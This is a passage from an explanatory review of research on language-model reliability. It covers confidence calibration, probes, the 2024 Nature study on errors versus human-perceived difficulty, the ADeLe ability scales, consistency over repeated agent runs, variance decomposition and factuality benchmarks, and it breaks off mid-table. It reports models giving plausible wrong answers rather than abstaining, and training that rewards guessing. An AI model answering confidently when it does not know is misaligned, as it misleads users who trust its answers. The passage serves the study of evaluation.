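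How the probes were trained may explain the trend better than model size does. They were trained on about 1,000 easy questions, on which every model was right more than 90% of the time, so the probes for more accurate models had fewer mistakes to learn from. On ARC-Easy, a similar set of easy questions, Llama was wrong 7.1% of the time and Phi-4 2.1%. At those rates, 1,000 questions would give Llama's probe about 71 mistakes and Phi-4's about 21. When Hager and colleagues trained probes on altered models that made more mistakes, the trend with size disappeared. The larger models' activations may therefore have contained useful information that the original probes did not learn to detect.

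### Training a confidence to be calibrated

The main purpose of the study was to train those probes on altered models. Developers may soon have few questions that a strong model gets wrong, so Hager and colleagues deliberately made models worse. They either switched off random parts of the network (dropout) or trained it to do badly on easy questions (unlearning). They then used the probes trained on the altered models on the originals.

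Dropout improved the Brier score on hard questions in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by improving calibration. For a probe that read Llama's activations after the answer on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, dropout cut the ECE from 0.55 to 0.18 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.62. AUROC rose in six of the 12 comparisons and fell in the other six. On ARC-Easy, dropout raised the ECE in five of six cases, including from 0.01 to 0.18 for one of Phi-4's probes. Much of the benefit on hard questions therefore seems to come from lower confidence in general, which worsens calibration on easy questions.

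Kadavath and colleagues found a similar limit in an earlier method, which trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, a measure called P(IK), for "I know". Models trained on trivia could partly predict which questions they would get right in mathematics and programming, which were new to them, but their confidence on these tasks was poorly calibrated. Each of two similarly capable models was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions reflected more than how hard a question was.

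Correcting stated confidence takes fewer resources, but temperature scaling often fails. With two outcomes, right and wrong, it cannot lower a confidence from above 50% to below 50%, however high the temperature. If a model is right 25% of the time and always states more than 50%, its ECE will stay above 0.25. Platt scaling avoids this limit because it also shifts every confidence up or down. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, Shen cut the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling and to 0.030 with Platt scaling. The AUROC stayed at 0.52 because neither correction changes the order of the answers by confidence.

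Corrected confidence scores are of limited use for deciding which answers to accept without checking. Shen used 200 marked questions for each task to look for a confidence threshold above which, with 95% certainty, no more than 20% of answers would be wrong. A user could then accept answers above the threshold and check the rest. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and task had such a threshold, and none did when the limit was 10%. For the largest Qwen model on TruthfulQA, 44% of answers were above the threshold, and 14% of those were wrong. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by between 1 and 31 percentage points.

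### Why the trends with size differ

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues explains much of the disagreement between these studies. According to the theory, training tends to calibrate the probabilities used to compute the loss, on data like the training data, if it stops before the loss on new data starts to rise. The confidence scores in these studies meet those conditions to different degrees.

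| Confidence | How training affects it | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier's probability | Scores it directly, but may continue after the loss on new pictures rises | Worse in 2017; later slightly worse on familiar pictures and better on altered ones |
| Base model's probability for a letter | Scores it directly | Better |
| Base model's agreement among replies | Scores it indirectly, through the wording | None when answers are short |
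| Assistant's stated number | Need not reward accuracy about its own answers | Lower ECE as accuracy rises; weak discrimination |
| Base model's entropy over a long text | Never includes continuing its own text | Slow improvement for text, faster for programs |
| Probe trained on easy questions | Shows the probe few mistakes | Worse, in three models |

Nakkiran and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why language models differ from image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers watched the error rate and often kept training after the loss had begun to rise.

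The two main studies of base models disagree. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration in larger models, while Nakkiran and colleagues found no trend with size. Small models may have trouble with the lettered answer format itself. Solved examples improved calibration in Kadavath's study, and Nakkiran's study used them in every prompt, which may have removed some of the small models' disadvantage. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring both kinds of confidence in the same models on the same questions.

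Calibration can depend on the task even for a well-trained base model. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, because a model that matches human writing will be confident in popular misconceptions. More training on similar text would not correct this.

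## Errors compared with what people find difficult

When a model's stated confidence is unreliable, users often judge by how hard the question seems to them, checking answers to hard questions and trusting answers to easy ones. This works only if the model makes its errors mainly on questions that people find hard.

### The 2024 study

The best-known argument that scale can reduce reliability concerns this habit. It comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2024. They tested OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models and BLOOM, an open family built by a large group of researchers. Each family included both base and post-trained models.

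The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and transforming information (for example, putting a list in order). The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from features such as the number of letters in an anagram, and matched these estimates to people's ratings. A question about Toronto counted as easier than one about Akil, a small town in Mexico. They wrote 15 wordings for each kind of task and classed every reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant. They also asked people to judge some of the replies.

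"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" (2024) measured whether models erred mostly on questions that people find hard, whether they avoided tasks beyond their ability, and whether rewording a question changed the result. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that the mismatch between models' errors and human expectations might shrink over time.

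Accuracy rose with size and post-training, and models did better on questions that people found easy, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, calls this the lack of a "safe zone". It adds that the newest models had improved mainly on hard tasks, which widened the mismatch. Small gains on easy questions are weak evidence by themselves, because they may only reflect a ceiling effect. Persistent errors on simple additions are stronger evidence, since the correct answers are not in doubt.

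The biggest change was in how often models avoided answering. Early models often evaded a question, while later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer. Unlike people, the models did not avoid hard questions more than easy ones. According to *Nature*'s news story about the study, among replies that were not correct, the share that were wrong rather than evasive grew with model size and exceeded 60% for several post-trained models.

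Rewording a question affected the larger and post-trained models less overall, so they were more reliable by this measure. It still had some effect at every level of difficulty, and a wording that worked well on hard questions could fail on easy ones.

According to *Nature*'s news story, people accepted roughly 10% to 40% of wrong answers as correct. (Futurism gives the same range for mistaken judgments of any kind, a rate with a different denominator.) Participants could recognise hard questions and had the option to answer "I'm not sure", but they still often approved wrong answers to those questions.

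### How accuracy and errors can rise together

José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told *Nature* that models now answer almost everything, which means "more correct, but also more incorrect answers" (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Avoided | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 40% | 33% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 29% | 75% |

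The later model is right twice as often, and each answer it gives is more likely to be true. But it also gives 50% more false answers, 30 per 100 questions instead of 20. If people accept a quarter of the false answers, they accept 7.5 per 100 questions instead of 5. Whether the later model is "less reliable" depends on whether the user cares more about getting correct answers or about not accepting false ones.

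### Objections and replies

The models in the study were already old when it appeared, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The researchers responded with a document of examples from four models they had not been able to include: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest 1% of tasks, the o1 models worked for 50 to more than 140 seconds, then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

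Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. They show that such failures still happened in 2024, but not how often. A pair of prompts in which one wording succeeds and another fails is particularly weak evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same wording.

Another objection is that size and post-training changed together. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) summarises the finding as a decline, in certain respects, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which differ in size, data and post-training. The LLaMA and BLOOM families provide better evidence because they include several sizes with and without post-training. The researchers treat "scaling up" and "shaping up" as separate changes, but their main finding concerns models that have undergone both.

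Post-training probably explains more of the fall in avoidance than size does. Kalai and colleagues argue that training can reward guessing over abstaining. Developers can reverse this, and some later models, such as Claude Opus 4, abstain often. The avoidance category also included replies that failed to address the question, so some of the early models' avoidance was not caution. A model that avoids easy and hard questions alike is of little use, although users can spot an evasion more easily than a false answer.

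The meaning of "reliable" is also open to dispute. An engineer might call a model more reliable if it is right more often and less sensitive to wording, and by that standard these models improved. The researchers accept that they are applying a user's standard. In the Universitat Politècnica de València release, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, describes the models as increasingly unreliable "from a human point of view". Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that, based on that standard, the researchers advise developers to improve performance on easy questions first and then have models decline the hard ones.

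### Rating tasks on 18 scales

A single difficulty rating may not show why a question is hard. Four of the six researchers behind the 2024 study later helped to develop a more detailed method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used it to rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long a competent person takes to complete it). A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

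Volume is included because a long task can be difficult even when every part of it is easy. If a model gets each of ten simple additions right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, even though the ten additions require the same level of quantitative reasoning as one.

Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, and the levels are meant to reflect how many people could answer a question. At level 3, a random group should need about 1,000 people to have a 95% chance that at least one would answer correctly, which implies that between 0.3% and 3% of people could. But the researchers set the levels by judgment, with help from education statistics, and did not test them on the public.

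GPT-4o rated the questions using written descriptions and examples of each level. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and then agreed on a final rating. GPT-4o's agreement with these final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The difficulty ratings therefore come from a model applying experts' descriptions, whereas the 2024 study used ratings from ordinary people.

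ADeLe defines a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that are rated no higher on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of 3,785 questions correctly and has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If the test contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The Rasch formula also separates ability from difficulty, but it estimates both from the results of many models, whereas ADeLe requires the results of only one.

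These profiles can explain scores that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, scored 90.5% on the school problems in GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, but OlymMATH requires much higher levels of it. The model also scored slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on the easy version of OlymMATH (61.8%), even though GPQA requires less reasoning, because GPQA also requires scientific knowledge.

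None of the 20 benchmarks in the collection measured exactly the abilities it claimed to measure. TempReason, for example, is supposed to test reasoning about time, but its questions vary most in how much everyday knowledge they require.

### Predicting success on new questions

For each of 15 models, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a small program to predict from the 19 numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. The program does this without running the model. They compared these programs with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler predictor that used an average of numerical codes for the question's words.

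The table shows the AUROC, with the ECE in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| What was new to the predictor | 19 ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| The whole task | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

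On familiar tasks, the ratings were better calibrated than the fine-tuned model but no better at separating successes from failures, as measured by AUROC. They had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned model when the task or benchmark was new. In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's secondary authors calls this AUROC advantage modest and suggests combining the two methods.

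Publicity for the paper overstated the result. Microsoft's *ADeLe* says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy, and AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* quotes a researcher who puts it at around 90%. The closest figure in the paper is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which applies to new questions from familiar tasks and measures discrimination, not accuracy. Accuracy would also be misleading here. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success for it would be 84% accurate.

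Much of the AUROC may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o scored 99% on date arithmetic and 27% on the chemistry benchmark. The published scores and question counts imply that a predictor given only GPT-4o's average score on each question's benchmark would reach an AUROC of about 0.81, not far below 0.88. The 19 ratings still reached 0.83 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks, for which no such averages exist. That is a real achievement, but it may come more from predicting how hard a new benchmark is than from predicting which of its questions a model will miss.

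The researchers also removed questions that had doubtful answers or on which two AI graders disagreed. These removals and a few technical failures cut the original set of 21,996 questions by 27%. The results therefore apply to questions with clear answers, and predictions would probably be worse on the messier questions that users ask.

### Whether larger models are more predictable

The detailed results in the 2025 preprint of the same title make it possible to compare models of different sizes. If larger models were becoming erratic, it should be harder to predict whether they will answer a question correctly from what the question requires.

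| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 46% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 35% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 56% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 70% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
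| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 75% | 0.84 | 0.70 |

In the Llama family, by contrast, the larger models were more predictable on both measures. The reasoning models became more predictable with size on familiar tasks but not on new benchmarks. Part of the rise may come from the choice of questions, because the collection has few that are very easy for weak models, and such questions raise AUROC. The preprint gives a similar explanation for the reasoning models' poor predictability on new benchmarks, where few questions were hard enough that the models reliably got them wrong.

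Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size, while reasoning training raised scores for logic and mathematics, even in a model with 7 billion parameters. Reasoning training also seemed to help with understanding other people's beliefs, although only about 300 questions tested this. In both families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the next largest.

On this evidence, reliability depends on how a model's abilities compare with a question's demands, and increasing a model's size helps most when the model lacks knowledge. This partly reconciles ADeLe with the 2024 study, because a person may judge a question easy when it needs little reasoning and overlook that it also requires knowing an obscure fact. Rating the 2024 questions on all 18 ADeLe scales would show how many of the failures on "easy" questions have this explanation.

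The 18 scales probably do not explain some other errors. They describe abilities that researchers know from people, animals and existing AI, and *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* acknowledges the assumption that these abilities cover what matters. Language models read text in tokens instead of letters, which can make a five-letter anagram harder for them than it looks, and none of the scales measures that difficulty.

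## Repeated runs: dividing variation among models, tasks and chance

Even a good prediction of whether a model will solve a task is only a probability. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task may succeed on one run and fail on the next. A benchmark that runs each task once cannot measure how often the result changes between runs.

### What a single run hides

Suppose model A always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while model B has an 80% chance of solving each of the 100. Both score about 80% in a single run. If each is run twice, A gets the same result both times on every task, but B does on only about 68 (64 solved twice and 4 failed twice).

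With more runs, evaluators can report the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts (pass@k) and the share that it solves every time (pass^k). If the runs are independent and the model's chance of solving a task is p, then:

at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success in all k runs = p^k

| Runs | A: at least once | A: every time | B: at least once | B: every time |
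|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | 11% |

The formulas apply to one task at a time. Putting A's average score into the second formula would give 33% for five runs, although A solves the same 80% of the tasks every time. Evaluators therefore have to calculate the figure for each task and then average the results.

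The "at least once" figure suits work that a user can easily check, such as code with automatic tests, while the "every time" figure suits an agent that issues refunds without review.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues, who measure reliability separately from accuracy, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent, using tools to complete tasks in several steps, and attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code or reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database.

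The researchers measured four dimensions of reliability:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs.
- Robustness is whether accuracy holds up when the researchers reword the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm this could do.

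Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA over the two years, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. They left safety out of the average because a good average can hide rare but severe failures.

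Progress was also uneven within the dimensions. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but rewording the instructions lowered some models' accuracy considerably, especially on GAIA. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their results vary more.

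The evidence for an effect of size is indirect. Parameter counts weren't published, so the comparison relies on product tiers such as "efficient" and "frontier". The researchers reduced randomness in the models' word choice by setting the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so some of the most capable models may have run with more randomness than the small ones.

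### Whether consistency is independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. Their formula for consistent outcomes makes it possible to test this. If p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task, the task's score is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Chance of solving the task | Consistency | Average score from five runs |
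|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Five runs overstate consistency because the results can be lopsided by chance. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run will succeed in either one or four of five runs almost a third of the time, and the formula then gives a consistency of 0.36 instead of the correct value of 0.

The consistency score is only partly independent of accuracy. At any accuracy, an agent can score 1 by always solving some tasks and always failing the rest, as model A does. But the lowest possible score depends on accuracy. If the average accuracy is a, the lowest score is (2a − 1)², which an agent gets when it is equally likely to solve every task. The score can therefore be anything from 0 to 1 at 50% accuracy, but it cannot fall below 0.81 at 95% accuracy.

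The lowest possible score also rises as accuracy falls below 50%. Suppose a small model has a 20% chance of succeeding on every task and a larger one has a 50% chance. The small model scores 0.36 and the larger one scores 0, although each is as inconsistent as its accuracy allows. This may partly explain the finding that smaller models are often more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues note that some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

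The formula equals 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where 0.25 is the largest value p(1 − p) can take at any accuracy. Averaging p(1 − p) over the tasks and dividing by a(1 − a) instead would remove the problem, because it would compare each agent with the least consistent agent of equal accuracy. Both models in the last example would then score 0, and model A would still score 1. The paper's appendix describes the measure as if it already included this adjustment, but the published formula does not.

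### Faulty answer keys and perfect models

Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. When they compared the two sets, accuracy was much higher and calibration clearly better on the 26 sound tasks. If an agent did all 50 tasks correctly with 90% confidence in each, but its work was marked wrong on the 24 faulty tasks, its measured accuracy would be 52%. It would look 38 points overconfident when it was really 10 points underconfident.

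Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency, probably because the formula gives a consistency score of 1 to an agent that does a task correctly in all five runs, even if the answer key marks every run wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately, even in highly capable models, unless a model is perfectly accurate. They accept that a model that is right 100% of the time is also perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. But current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

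Models with the same high accuracy can differ in consistency. A model with a 95% chance of solving each task on each run will fail about 23% of tasks at least once in five runs, while a model that always solves the same 95% of tasks will fail only 5%. Consistency is not always desirable, though. The researchers point out that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be of little use.

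### Dividing the variation into parts

With repeated runs, researchers can estimate how much of the variation in results comes from models, from tasks, from interactions between the two, and from chance. Statisticians call this variance decomposition. Suppose two models have these chances of success:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Model D | 30% | 50% | 40% |
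| Average | 60% | 50% | 55% |

Each model's average differs from the overall average by 15 points, and each task's by 5. If models and tasks had only these separate effects, model C would have a 75% chance on task 1 (55 + 15 + 5). Its actual chance is 90%, and the extra 15 points are interaction. The other three chances also differ by 15 points from the values calculated this way.

Squaring these distances gives a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225 for models, 0.05² = 0.0025 for tasks and 0.0225 for interaction. Chance adds the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.20. The four parts add up to 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, the total variance of a right-or-wrong result that averages 55%.

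| Source | Share of variation in single results | Share after averaging five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 9% | 26% |
| Tasks | 1% | 3% |
| Interaction | 9% | 26% |
| Chance | 81% | 46% |

Averaging five runs divides the variance due to chance by five and leaves the other parts unchanged. With only one run of each model on each task, the data cannot separate interaction from chance. If D solves a task that C fails, D may be better at that task or may just have been lucky.

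### Thirty runs of each model

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 models up to 30 times each on six benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic puzzles and programming to writing sonnets. It also used a single small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to compare ten reasoning strategies, such as asking for a step-by-step solution and searching through many partial solutions.

The largest sources of variation in both comparisons were the difficulty of individual questions and interactions, such as a model doing unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark or question. Differences between whole runs explained only 0.6% of the variation in the comparison of models and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies. About a quarter of the variation in each comparison remained unexplained (26.7% and 24.8%).

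The 0.6% figure counts only runs that went better or worse than usual as a whole, so it doesn't show that chance hardly matters. If a model solves question 3 but not question 8 in one run, and the reverse in the next, its score stays the same. Those changes are counted in the unexplained quarter of the variation.

Each benchmark had between 50 and 109 questions. If chance affected each question independently, the variance of a run's average would be 50 to 109 times smaller than that of a single result. Dividing the unexplained 26.7% by those numbers gives 0.2% to 0.5%, close to the reported 0.6%, so most of the unexplained variation is probably chance on individual questions.

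Variation between runs can change rankings. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the leading strategy beat its closest competitor in only 77% of paired runs. In the comparison of models, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the results steadier for the three strategies tested, so differences in temperature may not explain much of the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found.

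Size also had a different effect here. OpenAI's "Mini" versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each scored higher than the smaller "Nano" version, and their scores varied less between runs. Comparing versions from the same generation isolates size better than comparing product tiers across two years. But the studies also measured variation differently. Potatmitis and colleagues looked at the spread of whole-benchmark scores, which tends to narrow as accuracy rises above 50%, while Rabanser and colleagues checked each task separately. Agents also take many steps, so their runs have more opportunities to diverge.

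Some of the interaction in ReasonBENCH probably comes from the measurement. DeepSeek R1 scored zero on the sonnets in every run. A formatting problem or a length limit seems a more likely cause than a lack of ability, because one strategy achieved a perfect score on the same benchmark with GPT-4.1 Nano. Potamitis and colleagues say that zeros like this usually reflect the limit of a model's ability, but they attribute many of the zeros among the strategies to mismatched formats.

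### Agent leaderboards, mostly run once

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller interaction between models and tasks. The study analysed 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from nine agent benchmarks. It covered 54 models, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately, and 13 scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions.

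| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between benchmarks | 30% |
| Differences between tasks within a benchmark | 30% |
| Interaction of task and scaffold | 5.5% |
| Interaction of task and model | 4.0% |
| Differences between scaffolds | 4.0% |
| Differences between models | 3.2% |
| Other interactions | 7.0% |
| Chance and everything else | 17% |

The 4% of variation attributed to the interaction between task and model depends on the statistical method. A simpler version of the same analysis gives 0.4%, but it can push small effects towards zero when data are sparse. An analysis of the raw right-or-wrong results gives 4.7%. A method based on distances between results gives 24%, which Hardy and colleagues treat as an upper limit because the method can count unexplained variation as interaction.

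Differences in design probably explain most of the disagreement with ReasonBENCH. With up to 30 runs, Potatmitis and colleagues could see whether a model consistently did better on a particular question. The leaderboards mostly had one run for each combination of task, model and scaffold, so Hardy and colleagues could detect an interaction between task and model only if it appeared with more than one scaffold. They could not distinguish an advantage that appeared with just one scaffold from luck, and included it in the last row of the table.

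The benchmarks also differed. ReasonBENCH included both sonnets and arithmetic and gave every model the same direct prompts, so a model could fail a whole benchmark because of its format. Most of the leaderboards used at least one scaffold designed for the benchmark, which should prevent many such failures. The leaderboard tasks also varied so much in difficulty that benchmarks and tasks together accounted for 60% of the variation, leaving less for other sources.

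Hardy and colleagues used log-odds in their main analysis, which removes apparent interactions caused by floor and ceiling effects. This choice cannot be the main reason for the low figure, because their analysis of raw results also gave less than 5%.

A factor that explains little of the variation in single attempts can still affect a ranking. Averaging over many tasks shrinks the effects of individual tasks, but not an advantage that a scaffold gives one model on all of them. Hardy and colleagues measure how reliable a ranking is with a coefficient, the share of variation in average scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. Depending on the benchmark, it ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for combinations of model and scaffold, and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone.

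Adding more similar tasks, even without limit, would raise the coefficient for models by less than 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. Leading models are often similar in ability, which lowers the share of variation due to models. A comparison between very small and very large models would give a higher share.

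### How task length enters

The formula for succeeding in all of k runs also describes a task with k steps, if every step must go right and the agent cannot correct its mistakes. For continuous work, suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then:

success = e^(−rt)

Here r is the failure rate. Success falls to 50% at a length of ln(2)/r and to 80% at ln(1.25)/r. Dividing the second length by the first gives:

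0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32

If the agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. For 99% success, the tasks would have to last less than a minute.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes estimates of both the 50% and the 80% length. It measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, not by how long the model works. The table gives its original estimates for three models released in 2025. Newer models can do longer tasks, but these three show that the two lengths can grow at different rates.

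| Model | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Ratio | 80% length if the failure rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 | 93 minutes |

The 50% length grew almost fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% length did not quite double. But the uncertainty is large, with METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% length running from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

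The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a constant failure rate fits METR's data fairly well. But all three ratios are below 0.32, probably because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. If half the tasks had a failure rate ten times that of the other half, the ratio would fall to 0.24, because the hard tasks would cause failures even when short, while the easy ones would keep the average success rate up at greater lengths. A 50% length of one hour could therefore also mean that an agent always solves half of the one-hour tasks and never solves the rest.

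### How a metric can create a jump

When a task has many steps, a small improvement on each step can look like a sudden new ability. The table shows the chance of getting ten steps in a row right.

| Accuracy on each step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% adds 9 points per step, but it adds 55 points to the success rate for the whole ten-step task. Comparing odds does not remove the exaggeration, because the odds of success rise by a factor of 11 for a single step and about 18 for all ten. The same improvement also increases the number of steps an agent can complete with 50% success from about 7 to 69. Steady progress on single steps can thus produce rapid growth in the length of tasks an agent can complete.

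This calculation is central to a dispute about whether large language models gain abilities suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply.

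In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so it behaves like the right-hand column of the table. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many changes each answer needed to be correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models sometimes got the exact answer, though a short test had scored them at zero. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

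Defenders of emergence answer that exact match is often the right standard, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to the person who needs it. For that person, the jump from 35% to 90% is real. The critics are arguing about what caused the jump and whether anyone could have predicted it. A developer who measures accuracy on single steps may be able to predict it, but only after identifying which steps matter.

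Scoring may not explain every sudden improvement. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training loss fell below a certain level, even with a metric that gives partial credit.

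## Factuality results across released models

People choose between released models that differ in many respects, so comparisons of these models are less controlled than experiments that vary only one. Results on their factual accuracy come from independent testers, who put the same questions to every model, and from developers, who publish figures for their own models.

### How AA-Omniscience works

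*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The test began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six subject areas: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, it revised a question asking which case addressed a point of contract law to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough.

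The models answer from memory, without tools, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grading is strict and not entirely consistent. A model that names software version "1.5" when the reference answer is "1.5.0" gets the question wrong. Under its instructions, the grader accepts 100.2 million for a reference answer of 100 million, but treats 28.1 million as only partly correct for a reference answer of 28 million.

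The two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions − correct)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, which matches a confidence target of 0.5 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, although the models' instructions don't specify the size of the penalty.

### Results at launch

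In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. The table uses figures from Jackson and colleagues and from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

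| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
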